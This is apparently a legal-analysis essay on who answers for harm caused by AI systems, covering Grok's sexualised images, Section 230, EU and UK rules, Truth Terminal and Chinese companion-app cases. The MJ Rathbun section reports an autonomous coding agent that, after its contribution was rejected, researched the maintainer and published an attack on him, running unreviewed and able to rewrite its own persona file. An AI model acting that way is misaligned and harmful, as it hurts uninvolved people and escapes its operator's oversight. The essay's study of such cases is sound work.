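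X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 pictures of children in the CCDH's sample were still public on X. Some pictures remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Leaving the pictures up was a failure by X as a platform, because it would have had to find and delete them no matter who had made them.

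In early January the Grok account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", according to the broadcaster DW's report *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). A plaintiff would be unwise to treat this as a confession, because Grok's posts are generated text. Unless a member of staff wrote that one, it is no better evidence than the "admission" Starbuck obtained from Google's chatbot.

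### Whether Section 230 protects a reply that Grok wrote

X has a strong defence under Section 230 when a user makes a fake image with a tool other than Grok and uploads it. The defendant must provide or use an online service, the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and the information must come from "another information content provider". The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. X meets the first condition, and claims about harmful posts will often meet the second. The third is the difficult one for Grok's replies, because they would have to come from somebody other than X.

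Joshua Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, examined this for the legal publication Lawfare. He writes about users who ask Grok whether a war video is genuine, but most of his analysis also applies to pictures. He begins with the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a website for finding housemates. The site required users to answer questions about matters such as sex and sexual orientation, which housing law restricts. The court held that the site had contributed materially to the alleged illegality of the resulting profiles, so it was partly their creator and lost its Section 230 protection for them. It kept that protection for an open box labelled "Additional Comments", because it had not told users what to write there.

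Under this idea of "material contribution", a website loses its protection only if it contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Trivial help, such as correcting a spelling mistake or providing a font, is not enough. A website can be protected for one sentence on a page and not for the next, so a court has to identify exactly which information the plaintiff is complaining about.

X's best defence is that Grok, like the comments box, is a neutral tool, and that everything that makes the picture unlawful comes from the user. The user chooses the victim, supplies or points to the photograph, and types "remove her clothes". Grok will also put a hat on a dog or change the colour of a car. X could cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*, in which the Ninth Circuit protected a website whose recommendations and notifications were "content-neutral tools" for communicating.

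The plaintiffs have a good answer, because Grok itself generates the content they are complaining about. The user types a short request, and the model adds a realistic body that was not in the photograph. The user can't see the picture before Grok makes it, and it first appears in public under Grok's name. By contrast, the box on Roommates.com displayed only what somebody had typed, and the recommendations in *Dyroff* pointed to things that users had written.

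Villanueva's closest comparison is *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which the Fourth Circuit refused to protect a company that had allegedly introduced its own errors while processing public records it got from others. Grok's pictures fit that pattern well. X would have a much better chance of protection for a text reply that simply repeats a news report, because such a reply doesn't fit the pattern well.

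*Bouck v. Meta* (2026) raised a similar question about advertising. People who had lost money to fraudulent investment ads on Meta's services argued that the company's own AI tools had helped create the ads. The federal trial court in California apparently declined to dismiss the case under Section 230 at an early stage. If so, it assumed the plaintiffs' account of those tools was true and did not decide how much the AI had contributed. An advertiser who uses such tools approves and pays for the result, whereas Grok posts its picture without asking the user for approval.

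Even if a court accepted the comparison with the comments box, Section 230 would not protect X in every case. It has no effect on federal criminal law, which covers child sexual abuse material. Villanueva also suggests consumer protection law, under which a regulator could ask what the company led people to believe about Grok. But he notes that the Federal Trade Commission has set aside one of its own AI orders because the order "unduly burdens AI innovation", so states may be more likely than the federal government to try this approach.

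A company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case is now less able to delay the case by appealing. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, part of the litigation over social media addiction. Meta had argued that Section 230 gave it a right not to face trial, which would be worthless if it could appeal only after the trial. The judges held that the statute provides "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". A company can raise such a defence again after the final judgment, so it loses nothing permanently by waiting.

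The court also found that the trial judge's ruling was not conclusive, because she was willing to reconsider it, and that the Section 230 question could not be separated from the facts of each claim. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same result in 2016. A company may still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but the judge had already refused Meta's request in one group of cases.

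The ruling, though procedural, could matter a lot to people suing over Grok. If a judge in California rejects the defence, the plaintiffs can normally go on to demand internal documents about what xAI knew and when. The ruling doesn't bind federal courts in Texas, where X wants these cases heard, because those courts follow Fifth Circuit precedent.

### How the terms of service send cases to Texas

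Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleged that Grok had kept producing sexualised pictures of her after she objected, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that she had broken her agreement with X by suing in New York. Her case has since been transferred to Texas, but the transfer did not decide whether xAI did anything wrong.

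X's terms of service contain a forum clause, which requires users to bring any dispute in a court the company has chosen. Since November 2024, X has named courts in northern Texas. American federal judges normally enforce such clauses by transferring the case, even if the chosen court is far from the person suing. The user can resist by showing that they never agreed to the clause or that exceptional circumstances make it unfair to apply.

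KQED pointed out that the northern district doesn't include Bastrop, the Texas town where X has its headquarters. Goldman, the law professor who criticised the *Garcia* order, told KQED that companies usually choose courts near their offices and that X was engaged in "a form of judge shopping". X did not answer KQED's questions about its choice.

The same clause is at issue in a proposed class action in San José, California, where four people are suing under pseudonyms. Three of them are X users who say that Grok altered their pictures in the first five days of January. One woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found Grok's altered version the next day. A woman from Ohio says that the Grok account publicly posted at least six altered images of her within two days, and a man from New Jersey found two of himself. All three reported the pictures to X.

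xAI says that each of the three clicked a "Got it" button twice on notices about new terms and went on using X through June, which the terms treat as consent. It adds that three judges in the same district have already enforced the clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that xAI has produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and has not established which plaintiff saw which. The New Jersey man opened his account in March 2009, when, his lawyers say, the terms did not bind users to later changes. Goldman said that courts are inconsistent about updated terms and often look closely at how the screen was designed.

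xAI appears to have the better argument if its records really show the clicks, because courts regularly hold people to terms that they haven't read. It seems harsh all the same that someone should have to sue in Texas because X changed its terms while their case was under way, over a picture they never asked for.

The fourth plaintiff, called South Carolina Roe in the court papers, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child. She learned of this in February, after police had arrested him on charges involving child sexual abuse material. The images never appeared on X, so her claim concerns only the tool that made them and is the best test of whether the developer is liable for generating an image. xAI will also have more difficulty arguing that she agreed to sue in Texas, because she is not alleged to be an X user.

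In early August 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts still had to decide whether to transfer the case and whether to pause it during related criminal proceedings, as xAI had requested. He had rejected the company's attempt to overturn an order that let the four keep their names secret. Nobody had yet ruled on whether xAI was liable to any of them.

### Minnesota, Virginia and Oregon

State governments never accepted X's terms, so X can't use those terms to move their cases to Texas. Minnesota's legislature passed a law, almost unanimously, that lets the state fine technology companies $500,000 per violation for enabling people to create AI-generated nude images of real people. If each unlawful image counts as a violation, 100 of them could cost a company $50 million.

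xAI sued in July 2026, shortly before the law took effect on 1 August, arguing that it violated free speech. In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue, and he cited the financial and psychological harm to people in such images. But he also called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later. xAI gave notice that it would ask the Eighth Circuit to review the decision, and Minnesota has asked Frank to dismiss the lawsuit.

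xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared the fines. This rather undercuts the idea that only users can control what Grok makes. The company could evidently switch features off for a whole state, although doing so may also have blocked plenty of lawful pictures, which is part of its complaint about free speech.

In late November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and affiliated companies. The states allege that Grok generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexualised images despite the safety measures the companies had promised (Puri, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*). SpaceX responded that it has a zero-tolerance policy on child exploitation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

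The reference to promised safety measures could be important because Section 230 protects the company only from liability for other people's statements. If a state can show that the company advertised protections it did not have, that false statement is the company's own. The state would have to prove what the company promised and what Grok could still do afterwards, but not who created each picture.

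### Platform-safety law in Britain and Europe

Britain's Online Safety Act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. The regulator Ofcom therefore doesn't need to prove that X created the pictures. It opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026.

Ofcom did not open an investigation into xAI because of limits on what the Online Safety Act covers. The Act applies to services on which users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a picture a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the internet, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or the user can share it with others on the service. Grok could therefore produce the same illegal picture of a woman in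 its own app and on X, and Ofcom could act only over the picture on X. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, is investigating both companies and can look at how they developed Grok as well as how they used it.

In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to concentrate on illegal content. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), a case page updated on 14 October, Ofcom had discovered that accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X, but only in specific conditions. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed it, and Ofcom dropped that part of the inquiry for now. Ofcom has made no findings and plans another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most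 serious cases it can ask a court to have X blocked.

The European Union's Digital Services Act also concentrates on risk. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, and to send the authorities an extra report before they introduce a feature that could greatly change those risks. On 26 January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had met these requirements for Grok. The Commission also widened an older case to cover the systems that recommend posts. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* identified the provisions at issue as Articles 34, 35 and 42 and noted that opening the case did not prejudge the result.

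Vergnolle was still treating the case as open on 3 December. She has read the three annual risk reports that X has published under the Act, and X did not assess Grok in any of them. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that the duty covers every variant of Grok, because each is either part of X or a system related to it, though X could say that the chatbot is a separate service with its own provider. Her reading seems right at least for the @grok account, which posts on X in reply to X users, so its risks are hard to separate from those of running X.

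She also cites internal documents, reported by the *Washington Post*, that suggest Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is accurate, the company will find it hard to argue that it took proportionate steps. An investigation under data protection law is also under way in Ireland, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### The European ban on nudification tools

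Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans AI that generates child sexual abuse material. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

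A company that offers a general-purpose tool such as Grok can break the rule without intending anyone to make such pictures. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the test, under which a provider is liable if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that people report. A provider therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that a user typed the request, because the law expects it to plan for users' requests.

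The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain the new rules, give examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, and detecting abuse. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of such material. A provider that keeps control of its system through a website or platform may also have to follow up on misuse and report it. xAI has that control over the @grok account.

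The ban would still not have covered many of the pictures from January. It doesn't apply to realistic, partly nude pictures of adults if they show neither exposed intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. A picture altered to put a colleague in a bikini will often fall outside it, however humiliating the result. The CCDH's total of three million images includes bikini pictures, so it is not a count of images that would now be illegal under the AI Act. Pictures of children come under a separate definition, and other laws may cover pictures that the ban does not.

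The rule for deployers, the Act's term for people who use a system, is narrower. They break it only if they use the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The Act's general definition of a deployer also excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a teenager at home who turns a classmate's photograph into a fake nude would probably be dealt with under criminal law instead. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

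### The user's request and the company's picture

In January, X said publicly that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", as TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* reported. X also said that it removes such content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. The plaintiffs argue that Grok made the pictures and its owner must answer for them.

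X is right that these users did something seriously wrong. They picked the victim and asked for the picture, and most would have known she hadn't agreed. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime under British law to create intimate images of someone without consent or to request their creation. A rule that punished only xAI would let the person who wanted to humiliate her go unpunished.

But the most important difference from uploading is that Grok's user doesn't yet have a picture, only a request that the company's software can refuse. X's announcement on 14 January showed that the company could make Grok refuse a whole category of requests. A plaintiff generally can't use that later change to prove that the company was careless earlier, but may be able to use it if the company claims that refusing was impossible.

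The company's responsibility also grew each day the pictures continued. On 29 December it could perhaps have said that it had misjudged how people would use a new feature. By the time the three X users in the California case had reported their pictures, it had complaints about specific images, and it controlled both the account making them and the site showing them. X and xAI needed only to agree with each other to act, whereas a studio that rents a model and posts on someone else's platform might have to persuade two other companies.

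How much blame the user deserves depends on what the user asked for. Someone who told Grok to undress a named woman contributed far more to the result than someone who tagged Grok in July 2025 with an ordinary question and received praise for Hitler. X's argument for holding users responsible has some force in the first case but almost none in the second, because xAI had written the instructions that it blamed after its own investigation.

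A court could accept the plaintiffs' argument and still hold the user responsible. American law often allows a jury to divide fault between a person who commits a deliberate wrong and a company that carelessly made it easy, though the rules vary by state. The victim will usually have practical reasons to pursue the company, since the user may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money. A victim who wants to identify the user will probably have to ask X.

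## Truth Terminal and MJ Rathbun: personas that post without review

A user asked Grok for each of those pictures and so shared the blame. Other accounts post without being asked, on a schedule or in reaction to what their software finds online. If the operator doesn't review the posts, nobody reads them before they are published. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether it is fair to blame anyone for what such a machine does.

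### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, an artist and AI researcher from New Zealand, launched Truth Terminal on X in 2024. To generate its posts, he retrained Llama, a model whose weights Meta publishes, partly on conversations between chatbots. The account posted crude jokes, teachings of a mock religion based on an old internet shock image, and requests for money. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. By 2025 it had about 250,000 followers.

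In October 2024 an unidentified person created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, named after the mock religion, and Truth Terminal promoted it. GOAT was a memecoin, a token with no business behind it whose price depends on how much attention it gets. At its peak the following month, all the GOAT in existence was worth more than $1 billion on paper, but the price later fell by more than 90%. People had sent GOAT to Truth Terminal's digital wallet, so the persona had a financial interest in the coin it was promoting.

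A buyer who lost money could first try to recover it from the coin's creator, but the creator is anonymous, and Ayrey has denied being that person. The case against Ayrey depends on how much control he kept. In 2024 he described the account as only partly autonomous, because the model drafted posts and he decided which to publish. If he approved the posts about GOAT, he was in much the same position as the studio behind Lil Miquela. He could also have retrained the model or closed the account at any time.

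But approving a post does not make Ayrey liable for a bad investment. The buyer would still have to show that the post was misleading, and a joke is a weak basis for a fraud claim. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, said in 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities, so buyers generally lack the federal protections that shareholders have. A stronger complaint would be that the persona had received GOAT and did not say so clearly when it praised the coin. Anyone could look up the wallet, but the Federal Trade Commission expects prominent disclosure.

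The other parties had less to do with the promotion. Andreessen gave money months before GOAT existed and did not control the posts. Meta released a general-purpose model, which Ayrey then changed. X hosted the account but did not supply the model, so Section 230 would protect X far better here than it does for Grok's output.

Ayrey has since been building a non-profit foundation, Truth Collective, to look after the character's assets. He hopes that an AI will one day be able to own itself. For now, a foundation is a legal person run by humans, and a claimant could sue it and try to collect from its assets. Setting one up would not release Ayrey from liability for posts he had already approved.

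### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

MJ Rathbun is a much better example of a persona that posted without review. It was a coding agent, software that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, and ran on a free program called OpenClaw. Its operator gave it accounts of its own and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software.

In February 2026 the agent offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, according to the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The task carried the label "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, had written it up so that new programmers could learn from it. The project also requires a human to take part in any new code contribution, so he closed the request.

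According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent then researched Shambaugh's background and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character. The rejected request was where it shared a link to the post. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

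The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported comments from other programmers, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and kept it running for six more days.

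Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He relies partly on the account's activity record, which shows 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it cannot rule out a short message from the operator, who could have sent one at any time. The operator also has an obvious reason to play down their part.

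OpenClaw agents take their character from a plain text file called SOUL.md. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, to support free speech, and not to be an "asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The operator did not know when two of the more combative lines had appeared, and the agent could edit the file. Shambaugh noticed spelling mistakes that suggest a human wrote at least some of it.

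It is less certain that he could have won a defamation case. Calling a volunteer prejudiced against AI is mostly opinion, which American law protects. A claim would have to depend on the facts the software invented about him and how badly they damaged his reputation.

### What each party could have stopped

The operator could most easily have stopped the attack, by requiring approval before anything went on the blog. This would have taken a few minutes a day, since the agent was already reporting comments and asking what to do about them, but the operator told it to stop asking. The clearest fault in the case is that the operator left the post up. Even if nobody could have predicted the attack, the operator knew about the angry reaction soon afterwards and could have deleted the post then.

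OpenClaw's developers decided what the program would allow by default. In the standard personality file, they told each agent ["You're becoming someone"](#) and invited it to rewrite the file as it learned. They could instead have made agents ask before publishing anything about a named person.

 flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, a critical blog post, reports that the program's creator, Peter Steinberger, described an early public bot whose only access control was a sentence telling it to listen to him. That suggests he knew how loose the controls were, though not that he foresaw an attack like this one. An operator can also change free software, which makes it harder to blame the people who wrote it.

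The model developers probably knew least, because the operator switched between several companies' models and no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Still, one of those models wrote the attack and could have refused. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites, but an agent's request might have looked more innocent, for example if it asked for a blog post about a disagreement over code. If the model ran on the operator's own computer, its developer could not have intervened.

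GitHub, the service where programmers share code, hosted the agent's account and its public comments. It had no reason to know about the attack in advance, but it could have suspended the account once somebody complained. Section 230 would probably protect GitHub from liability. GitHub's terms allow automated accounts only if a person sets them up and accepts responsibility for them.

Shambaugh calls the agent untraceable. He could not trace it himself, but a court might have been able to. He could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked the judge to order GitHub and the model companies to hand over email addresses, connection records and payment details. Few victims would try this, because it costs money and a careful operator can still avoid being identified.

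An error by the news site Ars Technica shows how much difference a known publisher makes. Its article about the attack quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said, because a reporter had used AI and nobody had checked the result. Within days the site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised by name. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, so Shambaugh could not hold anyone to the half-hearted apology he received.

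### The responsibility gap

A comment from MJ Rathbun's account argued against blaming the operator. It compared the operator to a boss who can only correct an employee after the event, and claimed that an operator can do little more than add a line to the instructions. The comment is generated text and proves nothing about what happened. It is also wrong about the operator's power, since no employer can switch off an employee or rewrite their personality. But the philosopher Andreas Matthias had made a more careful argument of this kind in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*. It runs roughly as follows:

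1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must be able to predict its behaviour and to change it.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, and the operator decides how to use it. One of them therefore usually has enough control to answer for an accident.
3. A learning machine develops its own rules from experience, sometimes while it is in use. Its makers do not write those rules and may be unable to read them.
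4. Neither the maker nor the operator can then fully predict or control what the machine does.
5. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm they do.

MJ Rathbun fits the third step unusually well, because it could rewrite the file that defined its character. The usual reply rejects the first step. A person who cannot predict what a system will do usually knows that, and can be responsible for choosing to run it anyway. To be responsible for the attack on Shambaugh, MJ Rathbun's operator only needed to know that software that expresses strong opinions on a public blog might publish something harmful about a real person.

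This reply works well against careless operators but less well against careful ones. Suppose an operator tests an agent thoroughly and reads every post that names a person, but the agent still harms someone in a way no expert had anticipated. Choosing to run it was reasonable, so blaming the operator seems unfair. Matthias is right about such cases, but the law can deal with them without blaming anyone. Strict liability already works this way for owners of certain animals.

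Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) suggest in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that courts may be able to manage today's liability cases while treating AI as an object, but they expect harder cases as systems become more autonomous.

### Risky agents without intentions

The gap causes the most trouble where liability depends on what somebody intended or knew. Robby Starbuck's difficulty in proving actual malice at Google is one example, and vicarious liability raises the same problem. If nobody has the required state of mind, a company could escape liability by giving software a job it would once have given a person.

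The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a solution to this problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They compare AI programs to agents who act for somebody else but have no intentions of their own. They argue that courts should therefore apply objective standards to the people and companies that design and use the software, instead of looking for a state of mind inside it. Courts could presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether those people and companies took reasonable care to reduce the risk. In either case, nobody should owe less care because they used a program instead of an employee.

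For Shambaugh, this would mean that no one has to settle whether the agent acted alone. A court would ask whether a reasonable person would let such software publish posts about named people without reading them first. The operator would probably lose on that question, even if everything in the anonymous statement is true.

Under this proposal, Starbuck would still have to prove actual malice, because that test comes from the First Amendment and state courts cannot simply replace it with reasonable care. Judges also need evidence of what a reasonable operator does, and Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because he offered none. There may not yet be any settled practice for hobbyists who run agents at home.

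### Making the AI itself answer

Some writers would let victims sue the AI itself. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. They argue that an AI could have a duty to pay for harm without being conscious or having the right to vote. Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

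Leibo and colleagues borrow a solution from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if its owners do not appear. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI's money or "arrest" its software. Alexander and colleagues read the same tradition more narrowly. They see suing a ship or a cask of wine as a way to deal with absent or unknown owners, which does not make the object responsible for anything.

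The comparison also depends on the ship being valuable. A court that seized MJ Rathbun would have obtained some text files and access to a virtual machine, and the operator could have started a copy the same afternoon. It is also unclear what the court would seize, since the character ran on several companies' models. Truth Terminal fits the comparison better because it had a wallet of tokens. But a memecoin's price depends on attention and confidence, so a forced sale could destroy much of the value the claimants hoped to share.

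Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person that people in this debate often confuse. A company is a fictional person, which the law creates and can dissolve. A human being has what they call legal identity, which the law recognises because of what that human being is and which brings basic rights such as life and freedom from slavery. Only the company model would help much with compensation. Legal identity would not give an agent any money, and it would make a dangerous agent harder to shut down.

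### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, is considering a version of the company model. Its Secretary of State and the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai described the plan in a July 2026 commentary for Fortune, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They argue that autonomous firms will appear anyway, and that a legal form would give injured people a defined entity to sue. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the Secretary of State would run the scheme and that the chief executive founded the firm helping to build it.

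The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill dated 2 June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company, which would have exactly one owner. The company, not the agent, would be the legal person that owns property and appears in court. AICs could operate only in a supervised trial, with each test limited to 24 months. A state representative told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that the legislature will not consider the bill until 2027.

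Some of the draft would help an injured person. The owner's name would be on the public record, and the agent would have to document everything it did. A court would presume that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, much like one of Ayres and Balkin's suggestions. It would also presume that the company knew any fact that its agent possessed or could work out from its training, which would be very useful to somebody in Starbuck's position.

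The money would come first from the company's own funds. The owner would have to put in enough cash to meet a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, but the draft gives no figure. Insurance is optional. The company would also have to cover many of the owner's legal costs, which could use up money that victims need. If the company became insolvent, its annual state tax of $1,000 would be paid first.

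The bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that it is meant to keep owners from being automatically liable for the company's debts. If the company had adequate capital at the time, a claimant could not use agency law to make the owner pay for what the AI did. That would block the route Ayres and Balkin favour, at least against the owner. The owner loses this protection if they used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or should have known it was operating outside its stated purpose. The draft defines "wilful" to include an owner who merely should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind.

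Owners would also remain liable for their own conduct. If MJ Rathbun's operator had owned an AIC, Shambaugh could still have argued that the operator was careless to let the agent publish posts without review. The liability shield would matter more if the agent had caused harm even though the owner had been careful, the case in which the responsibility gap is most real.

The capital rules may weaken the shield much further. Suppose an AIC has a minimum capital of $100,000, holds just over that amount in cash, and loses a lawsuit for $500,000. To have adequate capital under the draft, its assets must exceed its debts plus the minimum, or $600,000. The owner must keep the company adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce that duty. Read literally, this rule would make the owner add about $500,000, the whole award. But another clause protects the owner from paying the company's debts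 "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to reconcile the two clauses, and the legislature would do better to settle the point first. Jenkins (2026), who objects to protecting owners at all, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton has also questioned whether the AIC would give them the protection they expect.

Someone like Shambaugh would get little protection from the trial's other safeguards. An AIC must tell its "counterparties" who owns it, that the state does not endorse it and how to complain. The draft defines a counterparty as an entity that does business with the AIC, and its definition of "entity" excludes individuals, so a person whom the agent attacks online would not receive these disclosures. The same definition seems to stop AICs from testing products on individual consumers, so a companion app probably could not join the trial.

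The Innovation Attorney asks in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* whether a court in another state would respect the shield if an AIC injured one of that state's residents. Joining is also voluntary, and an operator who wanted to stay anonymous would have no reason to apply, give the state a name and deposit money. The scheme would therefore mostly cover businesses that victims could already find and sue.

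### Whom the public blames

Most people do not seem to blame the AI first. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American participants six short stories in which someone used AI and harm followed. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about allergies. Participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). The researchers analysed 815 responses.

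| Party | Average rank before reading about AI, across the five groups |
|---|---|
| User | 1.72 to 1.85 |
| Developer or deployer | 1.96 to 2.06 |
| AI system | 2.17 to 2.27 |

The order was the same in every group, but the differences were modest. Random ranking would have given each of the three an average of 2. Participants had to rank the AI and could not declare a tie, so the survey does not measure how many people think software can be responsible at all.

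Participants then read articles that described AI either in human terms, with phrases such as "how they think", or as a tool. The wording made little or no difference to how people ranked the three parties. This is some evidence that calling a persona a robot or an agent does not distract the public from the people behind it, although one reading session cannot show the effect of years of such language.

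The stories were also quite different from MJ Rathbun's case. In most of them, a person asked for something and then relied on the answer or passed it on, so the user was clearly partly to blame. None involved an agent that published an attack nobody had asked for. The survey also grouped developers with deployers, although the company that trains a model and the person who deploys it may be responsible for very different things. MJ Rathbun's operator could count as either the user or the deployer, so the results cannot show where the public would rank that person.

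## China: courts and regulators on AI companions

The Americans in that survey blamed the user slightly more than the company behind the AI. Companies that run companion apps in China have similarly blamed users in court, saying they picked the character and steered the conversation. Chinese courts rejected this argument in a civil case over a celebrity's likeness and in a criminal case over obscene chats.

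### The companion named He X

A public figure sued a Shanghai company over a phone app for keeping household accounts. The Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories* identifies him only as He X. Users could create an "AI companion" to chat with and choose its name, picture and relationship to them, such as boyfriend or mother. Many chose He X as their companion and uploaded photographs of him.

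Users of the app could "train" a companion by uploading photographs, animated images and lines of text that suited the character. This was quite different from training a language model. Some users helped review the material, and the company's software then screened and sorted it into a collection for that character. When someone chatted with "He X", the app drew on the collection according to the topic and the character's personality. The company also grouped the He X companions by identity and recommended them to other users.

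The company said it only supplied the technology. Users had set up the character, uploaded the pictures and done the training. Its user agreement banned them from infringing anyone's rights, and it had deleted the companions after He X complained. A company that only hosts material can win with that defence in China. In another case in the same collection, the court cleared a short-video app that had only stored a user's clip and deleted it after a valid notice.

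The court held that the accounting app was different because the company had built its own purposes into the product's rules and algorithms, which directly determined how the core functions worked. That made the company a content provider rather than a simple "channel", so it was itself liable for the infringement. The court added that a software developer is more likely than an ordinary user to be able to get a celebrity's permission for commercial use.

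The training feature is the best reason for this result. The company did more than host users' uploads of He X's face. It asked users for material that would make the imitation more convincing, and its software assembled what they sent. The court's wording is much broader than necessary, since almost every recommendation system reflects its designer's purposes. If a later court took that wording literally, few large websites would still count as hosts.

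The court ordered the company to apologise and pay 203,000 yuan for economic loss, expenses and mental distress. The company appealed but withdrew the appeal, so the judgment stands. China's Supreme People's Court selected it as a typical case, according to China Justice Observer. Typical cases guide other judges but do not bind them.

Chinese courts have not always held the company liable in copyright cases. In Shanghai, a user trained an add-on for an image model to produce pictures of Medusa, a character from *Battle Through the Heavens*, and shared the results. The court ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan and cleared the platform, which had met its duty to take the material down, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). In a Hangzhou case over images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, the court accepted that the platform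 had not directly created the images but held it liable for contributing to its users' infringement because it had failed to take reasonable care, Hogan Lovells reported. Both platforms offered tools for making many kinds of picture, whereas the accounting app had a feature specifically for improving an imitation of a chosen person.

### The Alien Chat prosecution

Alien Chat was a companion app aimed at young people. Its developers created it in 2023 and connected it to overseas language models without the required security assessment or registration, according to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026). Police arrested two people in April 2024 after a user reported the app, and the service closed. By then it had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid. The Yangtse Evening Post (2026) put its membership income at more than 3.63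 million yuan, or about $520,000.

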